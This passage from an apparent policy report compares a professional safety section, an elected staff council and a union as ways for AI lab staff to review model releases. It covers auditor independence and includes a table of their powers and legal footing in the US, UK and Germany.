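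A council or union would slow down this kind of response less, because neither would normally have to approve the fix.

### Losing touch with the engineers

A section whose members only review finished models may know less about them than the people they are checking, as investigators found with NASA's safety engineers. Its members should therefore work alongside the training team from the start of a run and agree at that point which version they will test. In the invented case, discussing this at the start would probably have prevented the dispute, because the engineers would have mentioned the laboratory software weeks earlier.

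Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who come from technical or safety teams may end up checking controls they recently helped design, and recommend a cooling-off period. A small professional section has too few experts to leave many idle, but it can require that nobody rules on a test they built. Council members and union representatives usually keep their ordinary jobs, so they are less likely to lose touch with everyday work, though most of them would know little about biological testing.

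### The three forms side by side

With these rules, the three forms would compare as follows.

| | Professional section | Elected staff council | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its members? | Safety staff elect the officers; the board's committee must approve an officer's dismissal | The whole workforce elects them, with two seats reserved for safety staff | Union members elect their representatives |
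| Who controls its budget? | The section, within a guaranteed share of computing power | The council, from company funds where the law allows | The union, from dues |
| To whom does it report? | Its members and the board's safety committee | The workforce | Its members |
| What can it stop? | A release, for up to 14 days, unless the chief executive or board overrules it | Nothing, unless the company has agreed to seek its consent | Nothing directly; members can refuse certain work if the contract allows it |
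| What may it disclose if overruled? | Its full objection, to the board and a named outside assessor | Management's written reasons, to all staff | Facts about staffing and treatment of members, publicly; test results only where the law or contract allows |
| US law | No special status; members with real power over releases may count as managers and lose the right to organise | Company funding may be illegal if the council negotiates over working conditions | Strong rights to organise, but no duty on the employer to bargain over releases |
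| UK law | Depends on the company's agreement | Can be consulted, but has no legal veto over releases | Can win compulsory bargaining over pay, hours and holidays |
| German law | Depends on the company's agreement | Strongest footing, with consent rights on some subjects but not on releases | Can strike for a collective agreement, but not to keep a model off the market |
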